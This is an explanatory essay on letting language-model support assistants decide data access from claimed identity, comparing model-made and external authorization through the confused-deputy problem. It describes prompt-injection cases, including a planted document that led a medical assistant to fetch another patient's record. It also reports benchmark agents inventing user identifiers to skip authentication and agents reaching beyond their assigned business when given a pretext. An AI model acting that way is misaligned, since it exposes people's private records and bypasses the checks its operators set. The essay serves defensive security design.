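# Language models that decide access from claimed identity

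## How access is decided, and how a language model comes to decide it

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read a record, change an account or run a command. For decades, programs have done this by having a person log in, looking up what that person may do, and applying a fixed rule to allow or refuse the request. Some businesses now leave part of this work to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The business connects the model to its customer records, writes instructions about whom to serve, and puts it in a chat window where anyone can type. The model then has to determine from text who is asking, and the best evidence available may be the person's own claim.

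The people who build and secure these systems disagree about whether a model should decide access at all. Most of their terms come from computer security and are much older than language models.

### Authentication, authorization and the point of decision

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that requester may see or do. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), explain both by imagining a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a guard at its door. The guard has to know who may enter, and each person needs a reliable way to show who he is. On the shared computers of the time, the user typed a name and then a password. The name alone is a claimed identity, a statement of who someone is that nothing outside the text has confirmed. Once the password matches, the system has a verified identity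 and ties it to the session, the series of requests from the same logged-in terminal, browser or app.

A system that has verified a user's identity must still decide what that user may do. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Both agents are employees with valid passwords, and they differ only in what they are authorized to do.

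*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards agency NIST, further divides authorization into a decision point and an enforcement point. The decision point compares the request with the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". The enforcement point carries out that decision by letting the request through or blocking it. One program can do both jobs, but the distinction is still useful because an enforcement point can work correctly and still hand over the wrong record if the decision it received was wrong.

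Many organizations use role-based access control, in which permissions belong to roles, such as nurse or manager, and people get them through their role. According to NIST, administrators work out what people in each job have to do and then assign employees to the proper roles. If a decision also depends on where someone is, or on whether they have had recent privacy training, administrators end up creating a great many narrow roles, which Hu and colleagues call "role explosion". Roles are also too coarse for a shop, where every customer has the role "customer" but may see only her own orders. The system has to compare a fact about the requester with a fact about the order. Hu and colleagues call this more general scheme attribute-based access control.

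Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles. The one they regard as the main underpinning of a protection system is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A single check on entry is therefore not enough. They write that the principle implies a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. It also gives designers a reason to distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. Another principle, least privilege, is that every program should run with the smallest set of permissions its job needs. They offered all eight principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one may still be sound but should be examined closely.

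### What a language model receives

A language model answers using only what it learned in training and its context, the sequence of text it reads before replying. The context usually starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the business deploying the model. The rest consists of the customer's messages, the model's earlier replies, any attached documents, and the results of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model for other software to do something, such as look up an order. Engineers call a model with tools an agent because it can act as well as answer.

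OpenAI's software for its gpt-oss models shows how the parts come together. The package *openai-harmony 0.0.8* takes a list of messages, each with a role, and turns the whole list into a single run of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. Markers inside the run show where each message begins and which role it has. A Chinese translation of OpenAI's guide to the format, *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, lists the roles as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and gives that same order as the priority the model applies when instructions conflict. (What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message in this format.)

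These markers record which slot a piece of text arrived through, but not who typed it. A message from the real customer and a message from a stranger using her name get the same user marker. The order of priority does not help much either, because it ranks instructions, not facts. Tool results rank last, yet in a shop a tool result is often the only place in the context where the true owner of an order appears.

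Identity can enter the context in several ways, and they differ a good deal in what stands behind them.

| How identity enters | Who writes it | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Data that the application inserts after a login | The business's own software | A password or another check outside the model |
| The business's instructions, for instance that everyone in this channel is staff | The business | Whatever keeps outsiders out of the channel, if anything does |
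| The requester's own statement | The requester | Nothing, until someone checks it |
| A display name or an email header | Often the requester | Whatever the chat or mail service checks, which may be nothing |
| Text in documents, web pages or stored records | Third parties | Usually nothing |

Only a login gives the model a strictly verified identity, and even that reaches the model as text alongside other text. Display names look like system data because the chat software supplies them with the message, but many services let users type any name they like. Third-party text, such as a web page or an attached file, may also state who the requester is or what the model should do next. A model may wrongly follow such a statement as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

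### One order, two designs

Suppose a shop's support assistant is built on a language model, and order 4417 belongs to a customer named Helen Marsh. The order record holds her address, what she bought and when it will arrive. Someone opens the chat and asks to see the record.

In design A, the model uses a service account, a set of credentials that belongs to a program rather than a person. This account gives the model access to every order in the shop, but the system prompt instructs it to show an order only to its owner.

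1. The requester types that she is Helen Marsh, gives a postcode and asks for order 4417.
2. The application adds her message to the context, below the system prompt.
3. The model sends a tool call for order 4417.
4. The order system checks the service account's credentials, finds that they cover all orders, and returns the record.
5. The record enters the context, and the model compares the name and postcode in it with what the requester typed.
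6. The model either shows the order or declines. The "permit" or "deny" for this requester comes here, inside the model.

The order system's access decision at step 4 was about the service account. Nothing in that system dealt with the person in the chat. The model authenticated her and was both the decision point and the enforcement point, because no other component stood between its reply and her screen. If she had asked for a change of address instead, the model would have had to decide before sending the tool call that makes the change.

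In design B the order system takes the customer from the login session.

1. Helen Marsh logs in. The shop's login software checks her password and ties her customer number to the session.
2. She asks the assistant for order 4417.
3. The model sends a tool call for order 4417. The call has no field for a customer.
4. The software that carries out the call adds the customer number from the session, which the model cannot alter.
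5. The order system compares that number with the owner of the order. The "permit" or "deny" comes here, outside the model.
6. The model receives either the record or an error, and writes a reply.

A stranger who logs in under his own account and types Helen Marsh's name gets an error at step 5. Her record never enters the context, so the model cannot disclose it. The model can still make mistakes in design B, such as fetching the wrong one of the stranger's orders or misreading a delivery date, but through this tool it can reach only what the stranger is entitled to see.

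The security company Quarkslab built a medical demonstration of both designs. Patients logged in to a website and talked to an assistant that could fetch medical histories by patient number. When the system prompt had no access rule, a patient could get someone else's history by asking for it by number. Quarkslab then added a sentence that limited the assistant to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But text inside a document that the patient supplied still led the model to fetch another person's record. That attack failed once Quarkslab changed the tool to compare the requested number with the one in the login session, even with the original system prompt, which had no access rule.

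The patients were logged in from the beginning, so a verified identity existed, but it never reached the tool. The system prompt containing the rule had no patient number, so the model could not tell from it who the logged-in patient was. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small one from early 2024, and a current model might well have ignored the document. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of which check was missing, but not of how often such attacks work today. Quarkslab diagnosed a confused deputy problem, in which a caller gets a program with more authority than its own to misuse that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, when he described it in a compiler.

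A shop can also mix the designs by authenticating the customer outside the model but leaving authorization to the model. For example, it can log Helen Marsh in, write her customer number into the system prompt, and let the model, which reads orders through a service account, decide which ones to show her.

### Why businesses build design A

A business can arrive at design A by ordinary steps, though it looks careless next to design B. The design closely resembles a call centre, where a clerk often has a login that opens every customer's record, and the company relies on training the clerk to ask for the postcode before discussing the order. A business that replaces the clerk with a model can give it the clerk's account and script and have it running quickly.

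Old software is another reason to avoid design B. An order system built for staff may have no way to limit a shopper to their own four orders out of four million. Design B would require someone to add permissions for each customer or put a new layer of software in front of the old system, and that can be a far bigger project than building the assistant.

The savings also matter, because a model answers immediately at any hour and employees don't have to handle the conversations it finishes. Much of that benefit would disappear if the model had to pass every question of identity to a person.

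The strongest reason is that many customers have no session. Some bought as guests and never opened an account. Others write by email or contact support because they cannot log in. Design B fails at its first step for these customers, so the shop has to turn them away, send them through another check, or accept the details they give in the conversation.

### Authentication by conversation in tau-bench

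Developers consider this last option normal enough to test for it. Tau-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, is a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer, and the model being tested plays the agent, with a set of tools and a written policy to follow. Under the retail policy, the agent must authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding the account from an email address or from a name and postcode. These details are weak proof of identity, because a name and postcode appear on the label of every parcel the shop sends.

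*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking how well automated graders judge agents, still draws on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and describes customer service as one of the most common uses of agents. According to *Counsel*, tau-bench scores a conversation by comparing the final state of the shop's database with the correct one and checking that the agent told the customer what it had to. An agent that skips authentication and then makes the right change can therefore pass.

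In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters. They ran two small open-weight models on the retail and airline tasks and audited each conversation for broken rules, such as changing a record before verifying identity. They called the share of tasks that a model completed while breaking a rule "unsafe success". Most of it came from models that bypassed authentication by making up a user identifier instead of getting one from the customer. In the study's baseline, which is an example of design A, the simulated shop carries out each tool call immediately, so compliance depends entirely on whether the model follows its instructions. Larger models may make up identifiers far less often, but in this set-up their compliance would depend on the same thing.

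*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a newer part of the benchmark, has the same structure but stricter rules. It adds a simulated bank whose system prompt requires the customer to give any two of date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. A full name or a user number is not enough. In a sample conversation, a customer who has lost a wallet types an email address, a date of birth and a phone number. The model looks up the record by the email address, logs the customer as verified, lists the accounts and freezes two debit cards.

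The model must fetch the customer's record before it can compare the details, so the right answers are already in its context while it decides whether the person knows them. The system prompt therefore forbids it to reveal anything about the customer before verification. The model writes its own conclusion in the verification log. The prompt also lets one verification cover the whole conversation, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to examine this kind of remembered check sceptically. Human staff are a last resort, and a customer whose problem the model can handle has to ask for a person four times. Rho-Bank, the bank in Shi and colleagues' benchmark, is fictional, so its rules don't prove what any real bank does. They do show what Shi and colleagues regard as realistic support work, and the skill developers train into a model when they tune it to score well on the benchmark.

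### Three views

Opinions on what to do fall into three camps. The first holds that access decisions belong outside the model. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues common security faults, cites complete mediation and recommends putting authorization in the systems behind the model. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to app developers, likewise recommends that every service a model can reach authenticate and authorize requests itself. The second camp thinks that models can learn to weigh claims of identity, much as an experienced clerk does, and that better training will make them reliable enough. The third would have other software verify who the person is and the model judge what that person may have. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can distinguish a verified identity from a mere claim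 when both reach it in the same sequence of text and someone is trying to confuse it. The camps also disagree about whether the failures so far were the model's fault or happened because nobody built a check, how much of a real access policy a fixed rule can express, and how much outside checks burden the business and honest customers who cannot pass them.

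## The confused deputy, and how far the parallel holds

The term "confused deputy", which Quarkslab applied to its medical assistant, comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy describes the accident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and says he changed only inessential details.

### The compiler and the billing file

A compiler translates a program into a form that the computer can run. Tymshare kept one in a system directory called SYSX, and a customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. To learn which language features people used, the company had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. The engineers therefore gave the compiler a permission, called the "home files license", to write to any file in SYSX.

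Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The customer's and the compiler's permissions were each correct on their own. The customer had no right to change BILL, and the compiler needed to write in SYSX to record its statistics. The operating system checked the request, as complete mediation requires, and correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write there. But like the order system in design A, it checked the program making the request and not the person behind it.

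Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse every file in SYSX either, since someone with legitimate access may want output in that directory. Banning the name BILL would protect only one file, and programmers would have to add each new sensitive file to the ban. Narrowing the license to STAT alone, following the principle of least privilege, would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. In Hardy's account, the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler got its license.

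### Two sources of authority

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The customer lent it his own permissions by running it, and the license gave it others. The compiler was meant to use the license to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which of the two a request relied on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call authority that a program uses without selecting it ambient authority. They compare it to a door that has no key and opens for anyone entitled to enter.

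Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. With the customer's authority, the request to open BILL would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions for things other than files, so more of the system had to change.

Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A customer who knew the name BILL but had no capability for that file could not direct the output there. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". They argue that access lists, which record who may use each resource, cannot provide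 it, because a program can name a file without having the right to use it.

Hardy had a stake in the argument, since his company, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities prevent many of these attacks but not all. In the remaining cases, the attacker influences how the deputy uses capabilities it already has, without handing one over. Rajani and colleagues showed that tracking where each value came from can prevent these attacks too. An agent that picks an order to fetch because of something a stranger typed looks much like one of these remaining cases.

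### The same fault in web browsers

A web browser can be a confused deputy. When someone logs in to a bank, the bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request to that site. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2013) describes how a malicious page can exploit this. If the customer visits the page after logging in, it makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money, and the browser attaches the cookie as usual. The bank sees a valid cookie, assumes that the customer made the request, and carries it out. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery, and people reported 153 such attacks in the first ten and a half months of 2012.

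The bank correctly identified whose cookie it was but wrongly concluded that she had asked for the transfer. A browser works for its user but also follows instructions from the pages it displays. Waterken, a project for building web software on capabilities, compares the browser to Hardy's compiler because it cannot indicate whether a request is for the user or a page. In *ACLs Don't* (2009), Tyler Close attributes the fault to access lists in general, arguing that they cannot produce correct decisions once more than two parties are involved, because information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass between them.

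Websites have long defended against forged requests by putting a secret token in their own pages and requiring it with each request, because browsers send cookies automatically but not the token. Filippo Valsorda explains in *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2025) that since 2023 all major browsers have labelled each request as coming from the site itself or from another one. This allows a simpler defence, in which the server rejects any request from another site that would change something. The same rule applies to every request, and according to Valsorda it misses no forgeries in modern browsers. It works because the browser writes the label and the malicious page cannot alter it.

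### The parts of the parallel

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces Hardy's case to four conditions: the caller lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the caller sends a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. Design A, in which the shop's assistant reads every order through a service account, can meet all four.

| Part | Hardy's compiler | Cross-site request forgery | Support assistant in design A |
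|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The browser | The model and its tools |
| Caller | A customer | A malicious page | The person in the chat, or whoever wrote a document the model reads |
| Authority | The home files license | The bank customer's cookie | The service account |
| Resource | The billing file | The bank account | Order 4417 |

The deputy in the last column consists of a model and a tool, and people disagree about which of them is the confused deputy. Quarkslab says it is the tool, which fetched whatever record the model requested, and concludes that the problem is authorization, not AI. If so, ordinary programming can fix it. Quarkslab, for example, offers a version of its tool that takes no patient number and always returns the logged-in user's record. If the model is the deputy, the problem is harder to fix, for reasons given below.

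The table also leaves out a practical difference. Tymshare's operating system already knew what each customer was allowed to do, so the compiler could use the customer's permissions once the engineers gave it a way to switch to them. An old order system built for staff may have no shopper permissions to switch to.

### Misused authority and mistaken identity

The term "confused deputy" is now used loosely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to any agent that acts on an unauthorized request, a definition that covers two faults needing different fixes. The paper adds that developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority.

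Suppose a customer named Tom Reed logs in under his own account and asks for order 4417, which is Helen Marsh's. The session holds his correct customer number, but the model fetches the order through the service account and shows him her address. The fault is misused authority, because the system identified Tom correctly but used the deputy's permissions instead of his. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves "confused deputy" for this case. In its example, an authenticated employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own access. The fix is to check the request against the permissions of the person asking. A stronger login would not help, because the existing login already identified the person correctly.

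In design B, the order system uses the customer number from the session. Suppose the shop lets people log in with just a name and a postcode. A stranger copies Helen's from a parcel, logs in as her, and asks the assistant for order 4417. The order system checks that Helen may see the order and returns it. No program has used more authority than Helen has. The fault is impersonation, and the shop has to fix it by requiring better proof of identity, such as a code sent to the email address on the account. Tighter permissions would keep the stranger away from other customers' orders but would not protect Helen's.

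Design A often has both faults, which helps explain why people treat them as one. The model accepts a stranger's claim to be Helen, and the service account would have opened any order regardless of who asked. Fixing only one fault leaves the shop exposed to the other. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a system shared by many businesses, with a separate fix for each fault. The design removes the field where an agent could name a business, so the agent can't request another business's data. To stop callers from claiming a false identity, it discards any identity claims in the request and accepts only a credential signed by the login service.

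Planted text can cause trouble even when the shop has made both repairs. Suppose Helen logs in properly and gives the assistant a document in which someone has hidden an instruction to change her delivery address. The shop knows who she is, and she is allowed to change her own address, but she never asked to. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" for this situation. Nik Kale, a security engineer writing in SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), similarly says that identity controls in general establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it. Helen's case also involves misused authority, but the authority is now her own. It closely resembles the forged bank transfer, in which a genuine cookie accompanied a forged request.

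### Where the parallel breaks

Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules, so the same file name would have caused the same damage every time, and a repair would have kept working. The programmers also knew whether each file write in the compiler's code was for statistics or debugging output. They lacked only a way to pass this information to the operating system.

Tymshare's first repair does not carry over to language models, because they have no such separate points. The same process produces every tool call from everything in the context, so a model given two hats would have to choose between them based on that context, which an attacker may have helped to write.

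Baig and colleagues call such a program a "stochastic deputy". Like the compiler, it has more authority than the request needs, but unlike the compiler, it may respond differently to identical inputs, and it receives instructions and data through a single channel. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) draw much the same contrast in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, and add that authority in these systems passes through many parties. A user may instruct one agent, which instructs a second, which calls a tool with a valid credential. The service at the end can authenticate its caller but cannot tell that a line in somebody's email prompted the request.

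Testing is also less informative for a language model than for a compiler. Baig and colleagues point out that passing a number of trials puts an upper bound on the failure rate but does not rule out failure. If a model refuses improper requests in all of 1,000 independent trials, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a failure rate of about 0.3%. A shop that receives a million such requests a year could then see about 3,000 failures. That estimate holds only if real requests resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

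A user can also argue with a model, whereas Tymshare's customer could give the compiler a file name but not a reason. Baig and colleagues tested agents whose credentials covered several businesses' data. In 41 trials, they gave the agents a plausible pretext for looking beyond the business they were working on, and in 26 the agents tried to do so. The tool correctly checked each of those requests against the credential and fulfilled all 26, because the credential covered the data. The outcome therefore depended on the agents' choice, which the fixed check had no basis for blocking.

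Hardy's deeper remedy, capabilities, applies to language models better than the hats do, because it does not depend on the deputy choosing well. If the software around the model holds a reference only to Helen's orders, the model has no wider authority to misuse. The reference has to stay in the software because a model handles only text, and Miller and colleagues point out that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data so that a program cannot copy one out as text. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies capability discipline from end to end. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of three agent toolkits, found that by default they control which tools a model can use but do not authorize each call.

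### The NCSC's "inherently confusable" deputy

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses Hardy's term. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security staff who thought prompt injection was a new form of SQL injection, an old database attack. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or a number, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending their own command separately from the typed text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

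He therefore proposes to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but that with a model the risk can only be reduced. Training a model to prioritize its instructions, or marking which text is data, makes attacks harder, but he advises readers to beware of any product that claims to stop them. He puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He likes the simplicity of the rule that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. He concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

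The post argues from how models work and reports no measurements. It claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. The case for limiting a model's privileges does not depend on a fix being impossible, because even a small failure rate matters when the model can open every order in the shop.

The post also covers only part of the shop's problem. A stranger who types that she is Helen Marsh is making a false statement in the place where customers are supposed to write, not hiding an instruction in data. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe her.

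## The view that access decisions belong outside the model

People who hold this view would have software outside the model establish who the requester is and what she may see. The model would do the rest of the job, which is to understand the question, choose a tool and write the answer. It might still wrongly believe a stranger who types that she is Helen Marsh, but that mistake would not give the stranger access to any records.

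### OWASP's advice and NIST's open questions

In its entry on excessive agency, OWASP advises developers against "relying on an LLM to decide if an action is allowed". OWASP assumes that models will sometimes go wrong. The entry covers any damaging action that follows from a model's output, whether the cause was an attack, a badly written prompt or an invented fact. OWASP attributes the damage to the tools, permissions and independence that the developer gave the model.

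One of OWASP's examples closely resembles design A. In it, a tool meant to read one user's documents logs in to the document store with a privileged account that can open everyone's. OWASP recommends carrying out each action "in the context of that specific user", with the fewest privileges needed. It also wants a person to approve high-impact actions. It lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

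OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August. Excessive agency rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2025) also released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, which includes the category "Identity and Privilege Abuse". That category includes confused deputy attacks, according to *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* by Auth0, which sells login and authorization software. OWASP says the August edition is based on thousands of real incidents, but a ranking does not show how often each fault causes harm.

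NIST has been more cautious. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft that NIST opened for comment in February, consists mostly of questions. These include how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle authority that a person delegates to it. Booth and colleagues never state that a model must not decide access. But the standards they propose to test all rely on software outside the model to issue credentials or apply rules, so NIST's project leans towards this view without arguing for it.

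The project will begin with agents that companies use internally and may later cover public-facing ones, such as the shop's assistant. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of the draft's authors.

Security researchers Surapani and colleagues write that the model planning an agent's work "is not an inherently trusted decision-maker". They would authorize every tool call separately, because that is when text becomes an action. Besides checking for a valid credential, the system would have to establish whose authority the agent is using, for which task and within what limits.

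### The argument from text the requester controls

The case for moving the decision out of the model rests on a short argument.

1. The requester can write part of the model's input.
2. The model's output depends on all of its input.
3. If the model makes the access decision, that decision therefore depends partly on text the requester controls.

Step 1 is true of any chat, and step 2 holds because a model produces its reply from everything in its context. Training can make the model give some of that text little weight, but developers have no setting that reduces that weight to zero.

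The real objection to letting a model decide access is that nobody can list the texts that would change its answer, so nobody can bound the requester's influence on the decision. Objecting to any reliance on text that the requester controls would also rule out passwords, since a login decision depends completely on what the requester types. But login software applies a fixed comparison that only one string can pass, and a story about a lost phone or an urgent delivery can't replace that string.

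The same distinction explains why design B can let the requester type an order number. Her text determines which order the system checks, but not the identity the system assigns her or the rule it applies.

The argument also does not show how often a model would be persuaded to grant access wrongly. A well-trained model might refuse every unauthorised person, and people who favour training hope it will. People who want the decision made outside the model reply that a shop cannot know in advance whether its model will do so.

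*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also argues that ordinary language is too vague to serve as an access policy, even when there is no attacker. Someone who tells an agent to handle her travel has not set a spending limit, ruled out non-refundable tickets or decided who may see her passport. If the agent's permissions are defined only by that request, the model has to invent the missing limits. The paper proposes an authorization layer that turns the request into named resources, permitted operations and limits on time and money.

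### The requirement stated formally

Let s be the subject, the person the system is acting for. Let a be the action, r the resource and c the circumstances, such as the time of day or the size of a refund. The decision point computes D(s, a, r, c), which is either "permit" or "deny".

To express the influence of the chat, add h for the conversation, meaning everything in the model's context. The requirement then has two parts:

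D(s, a, r, c, h) = D(s, a, r, c, h′) for every pair of conversations h and h′

s = the subject of the verified session

The decision must be the same for every possible conversation, and the subject must come from a login that the conversation cannot change. The conversation must not be able to change the circumstances, c, either. If c includes the fact that a manager has approved a refund, and the model supplies that fact, the conversation can still affect the decision.

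Neither part is enough alone. The order system in design A meets the first part because it lets the service account read order 4417 whatever anyone types, but it fails the second because its subject is the service account. The mixed design has the right subject because the shop logs Helen in, but it fails the first part because the model chooses which orders to show her.

A system that meets both parts has a useful guarantee. Let P(s, c) be the set of all actions on resources that the rule permits for this subject in these circumstances. The conversation may lead the model to request anything at all, but the only requests that go through are those in P(s, c):

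executed(h) ⊆ P(s, c) for every conversation h

The guarantee would hold whatever the model does, even if it were badly trained or an attacker controlled it completely, as long as every route to the records passes through the check. Testing is also easier, because a tester can work through the kinds of subject, action and resource that the rule distinguishes instead of trying endless rewordings of the same request.

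The guarantee does not ensure that P(s, c) is the right set or that the model chooses well among permitted actions. A shop that writes a careless rule will enforce it as written. The hidden instruction to change Helen's delivery address would still succeed in her own session, because she is allowed to change it.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares the goal to noninterference, a property from formal security research under which untrustworthy inputs cannot influence sensitive actions. Full noninterference would stop the hidden instruction, but it would also prevent a document such as Helen's new lease from influencing an address change she wanted. The requirement on D is weaker and more practical because it fixes which actions are possible and lets the conversation determine which of them is taken.

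The conversation can influence authorization without weakening the guarantee. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that contextual information can inform a decision without itself granting authority. For example, if the chat looks suspicious, a shop could let the model refuse a request that the rule permits. The conversation could then only add refusals, so everything that went through would still be in P(s, c).

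*Before the Tool Call* (2026) specifies part of the same requirement. It defines an authorization function that doesn't use a model and always gives the same decision for the same inputs. The function must answer every valid request, deny access if a credential has expired or the rules are unavailable, be impossible to bypass, and write a signed log entry each time. Repeatability alone would not protect Helen, because if one of the inputs is a customer name that the model filled in, the function will return the same wrong answer every time.

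*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) closes that gap with a rule that only an external authenticator, never text from the user or the model, can update the system's record of who someone is. The rule is meant to stop a model from writing in a summary that the user is a verified developer, and another component from later reading that summary as established fact. In the paper's experiments, Qwen and Mistral models accepted identities without verification but did not relax their limits on what they would disclose or allow, so the harmful copying is a risk the paper describes but did not observe. The paper proposes storing every role with its issuer, level of assurance and expiry date, and preventing generated text from creating or upgrading the issuer and the assurance level. The verification log at the fictional Rho-Bank, where the model records its own conclusion that a customer is genuine,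 would not qualify as authentication under this rule.

### The check, step by step

Design B meets the requirement. The steps below add the parts that carry Helen's identity from the login to the decision.

1. Helen logs in. The login server verifies her password and issues a token, a short signed record that contains her customer number, the service it is meant for and an expiry time.
2. The application keeps the token and does not put it in the model's context.
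3. Helen asks about her order, and the model sends a tool call with one field, the order number 4417. The tool's definition has no field for a customer.
4. The application attaches Helen's token to the call and sends both to the tool server, the program that carries out tool calls.
5. The tool server checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether it was meant for this server. It reads the subject from the token and looks up the order's owner in the shop's database.
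6. A policy engine, which is the decision point, applies the shop's rule to these facts.
7. The tool server, as the enforcement point, returns either the record or an error.

On step 2, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), that the model "MUST NOT have access" to credentials, because an attacker could talk it into using or revealing them. The IETF sets many of the internet's technical standards. The missing field in step 3 follows the shorter of the two fixes in Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem*.

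The rule itself can be very short:

```
permit   if action = read
         and order.owner = subject.customer
deny     in every other case
```

Suppose Helen is customer 2051 and Tom Reed is customer 3378. Helen asks for her order. Tom, logged in under his own account, says he is Helen, gives her postcode and asks for the same order.

| Input to the rule | Where it comes from | Helen's request | Tom's request |
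|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The token | Customer 2051 | Customer 3378 |
| Action | The tool called | Read | Read |
| Resource | The model's tool call | Order 4417 | Order 4417 |
| Owner | The shop's database | Customer 2051 | Customer 2051 |
| Decision | The policy engine | Permit | Deny |

Tom's story may convince the model, but the table has no place for it. The model can repeat the call, but the application will attach Tom's token each time. The model can also tell Tom that it has overridden the refusal, but that would be false, since it never received the record. A careful shop also returns the same error for an order that does not exist, so that Tom cannot find out which order numbers are real.

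*aiAuthZ* (2026) adapts the check to sessions where more than one person gives instructions. Each user has a secret key for signing messages, and the active user is whoever most recently sent a message with a valid signature. The software running the agent must attach that message's identifier to every tool call, so the check can trace each call to a particular person.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) controls access at a point between the agent's tools and the systems behind them, which would help a shop whose old order system cannot make the comparison itself. The party responsible for the data sets the maximum access, and a second policy for each agent can only narrow it. Some requests can also wait for a decision by someone outside the agent. The paper states that its guarantee depends on trustworthy identities and on an owner's policy that accurately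 sets out the limits the owner intended.

It is less certain how far working systems deliver the guarantee. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, counts twelve that enforce their policies deterministically, either with ordinary software or by asking the user. It excludes any system in which a language model writes the enforcement code. Many of the systems it covers define their policies formally, but none comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct. The mathematics therefore describes the intended design, and a programming mistake can still break the guarantee.

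### Acting with the user's narrower rights

The shop's assistant acts for the shop, which controls every component in the chain. The arrangement is more complicated when Helen uses a personal agent to follow her deliveries from a dozen shops. The agent only needs to read delivery dates, but with her password it could do everything she can, including cancel orders and change addresses. Delegated access lets her lend it a limited part of her authority.

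*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that an agent should have its own identity and should not impersonate its user. Each service can then apply separate limits to the person and the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent's authority to the intersection of the rights held along the chain of delegation. For Helen's agent, that means:

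effective rights = Helen's rights ∩ the agent's rights ∩ the rights Helen granted for this task

For example, Helen may be allowed to read, change and cancel her orders, while the agent is allowed to read and change orders. If she grants the agent only read access, it can only read her orders. It can never gain access to Tom's orders through her, because she has no right to access them herself.

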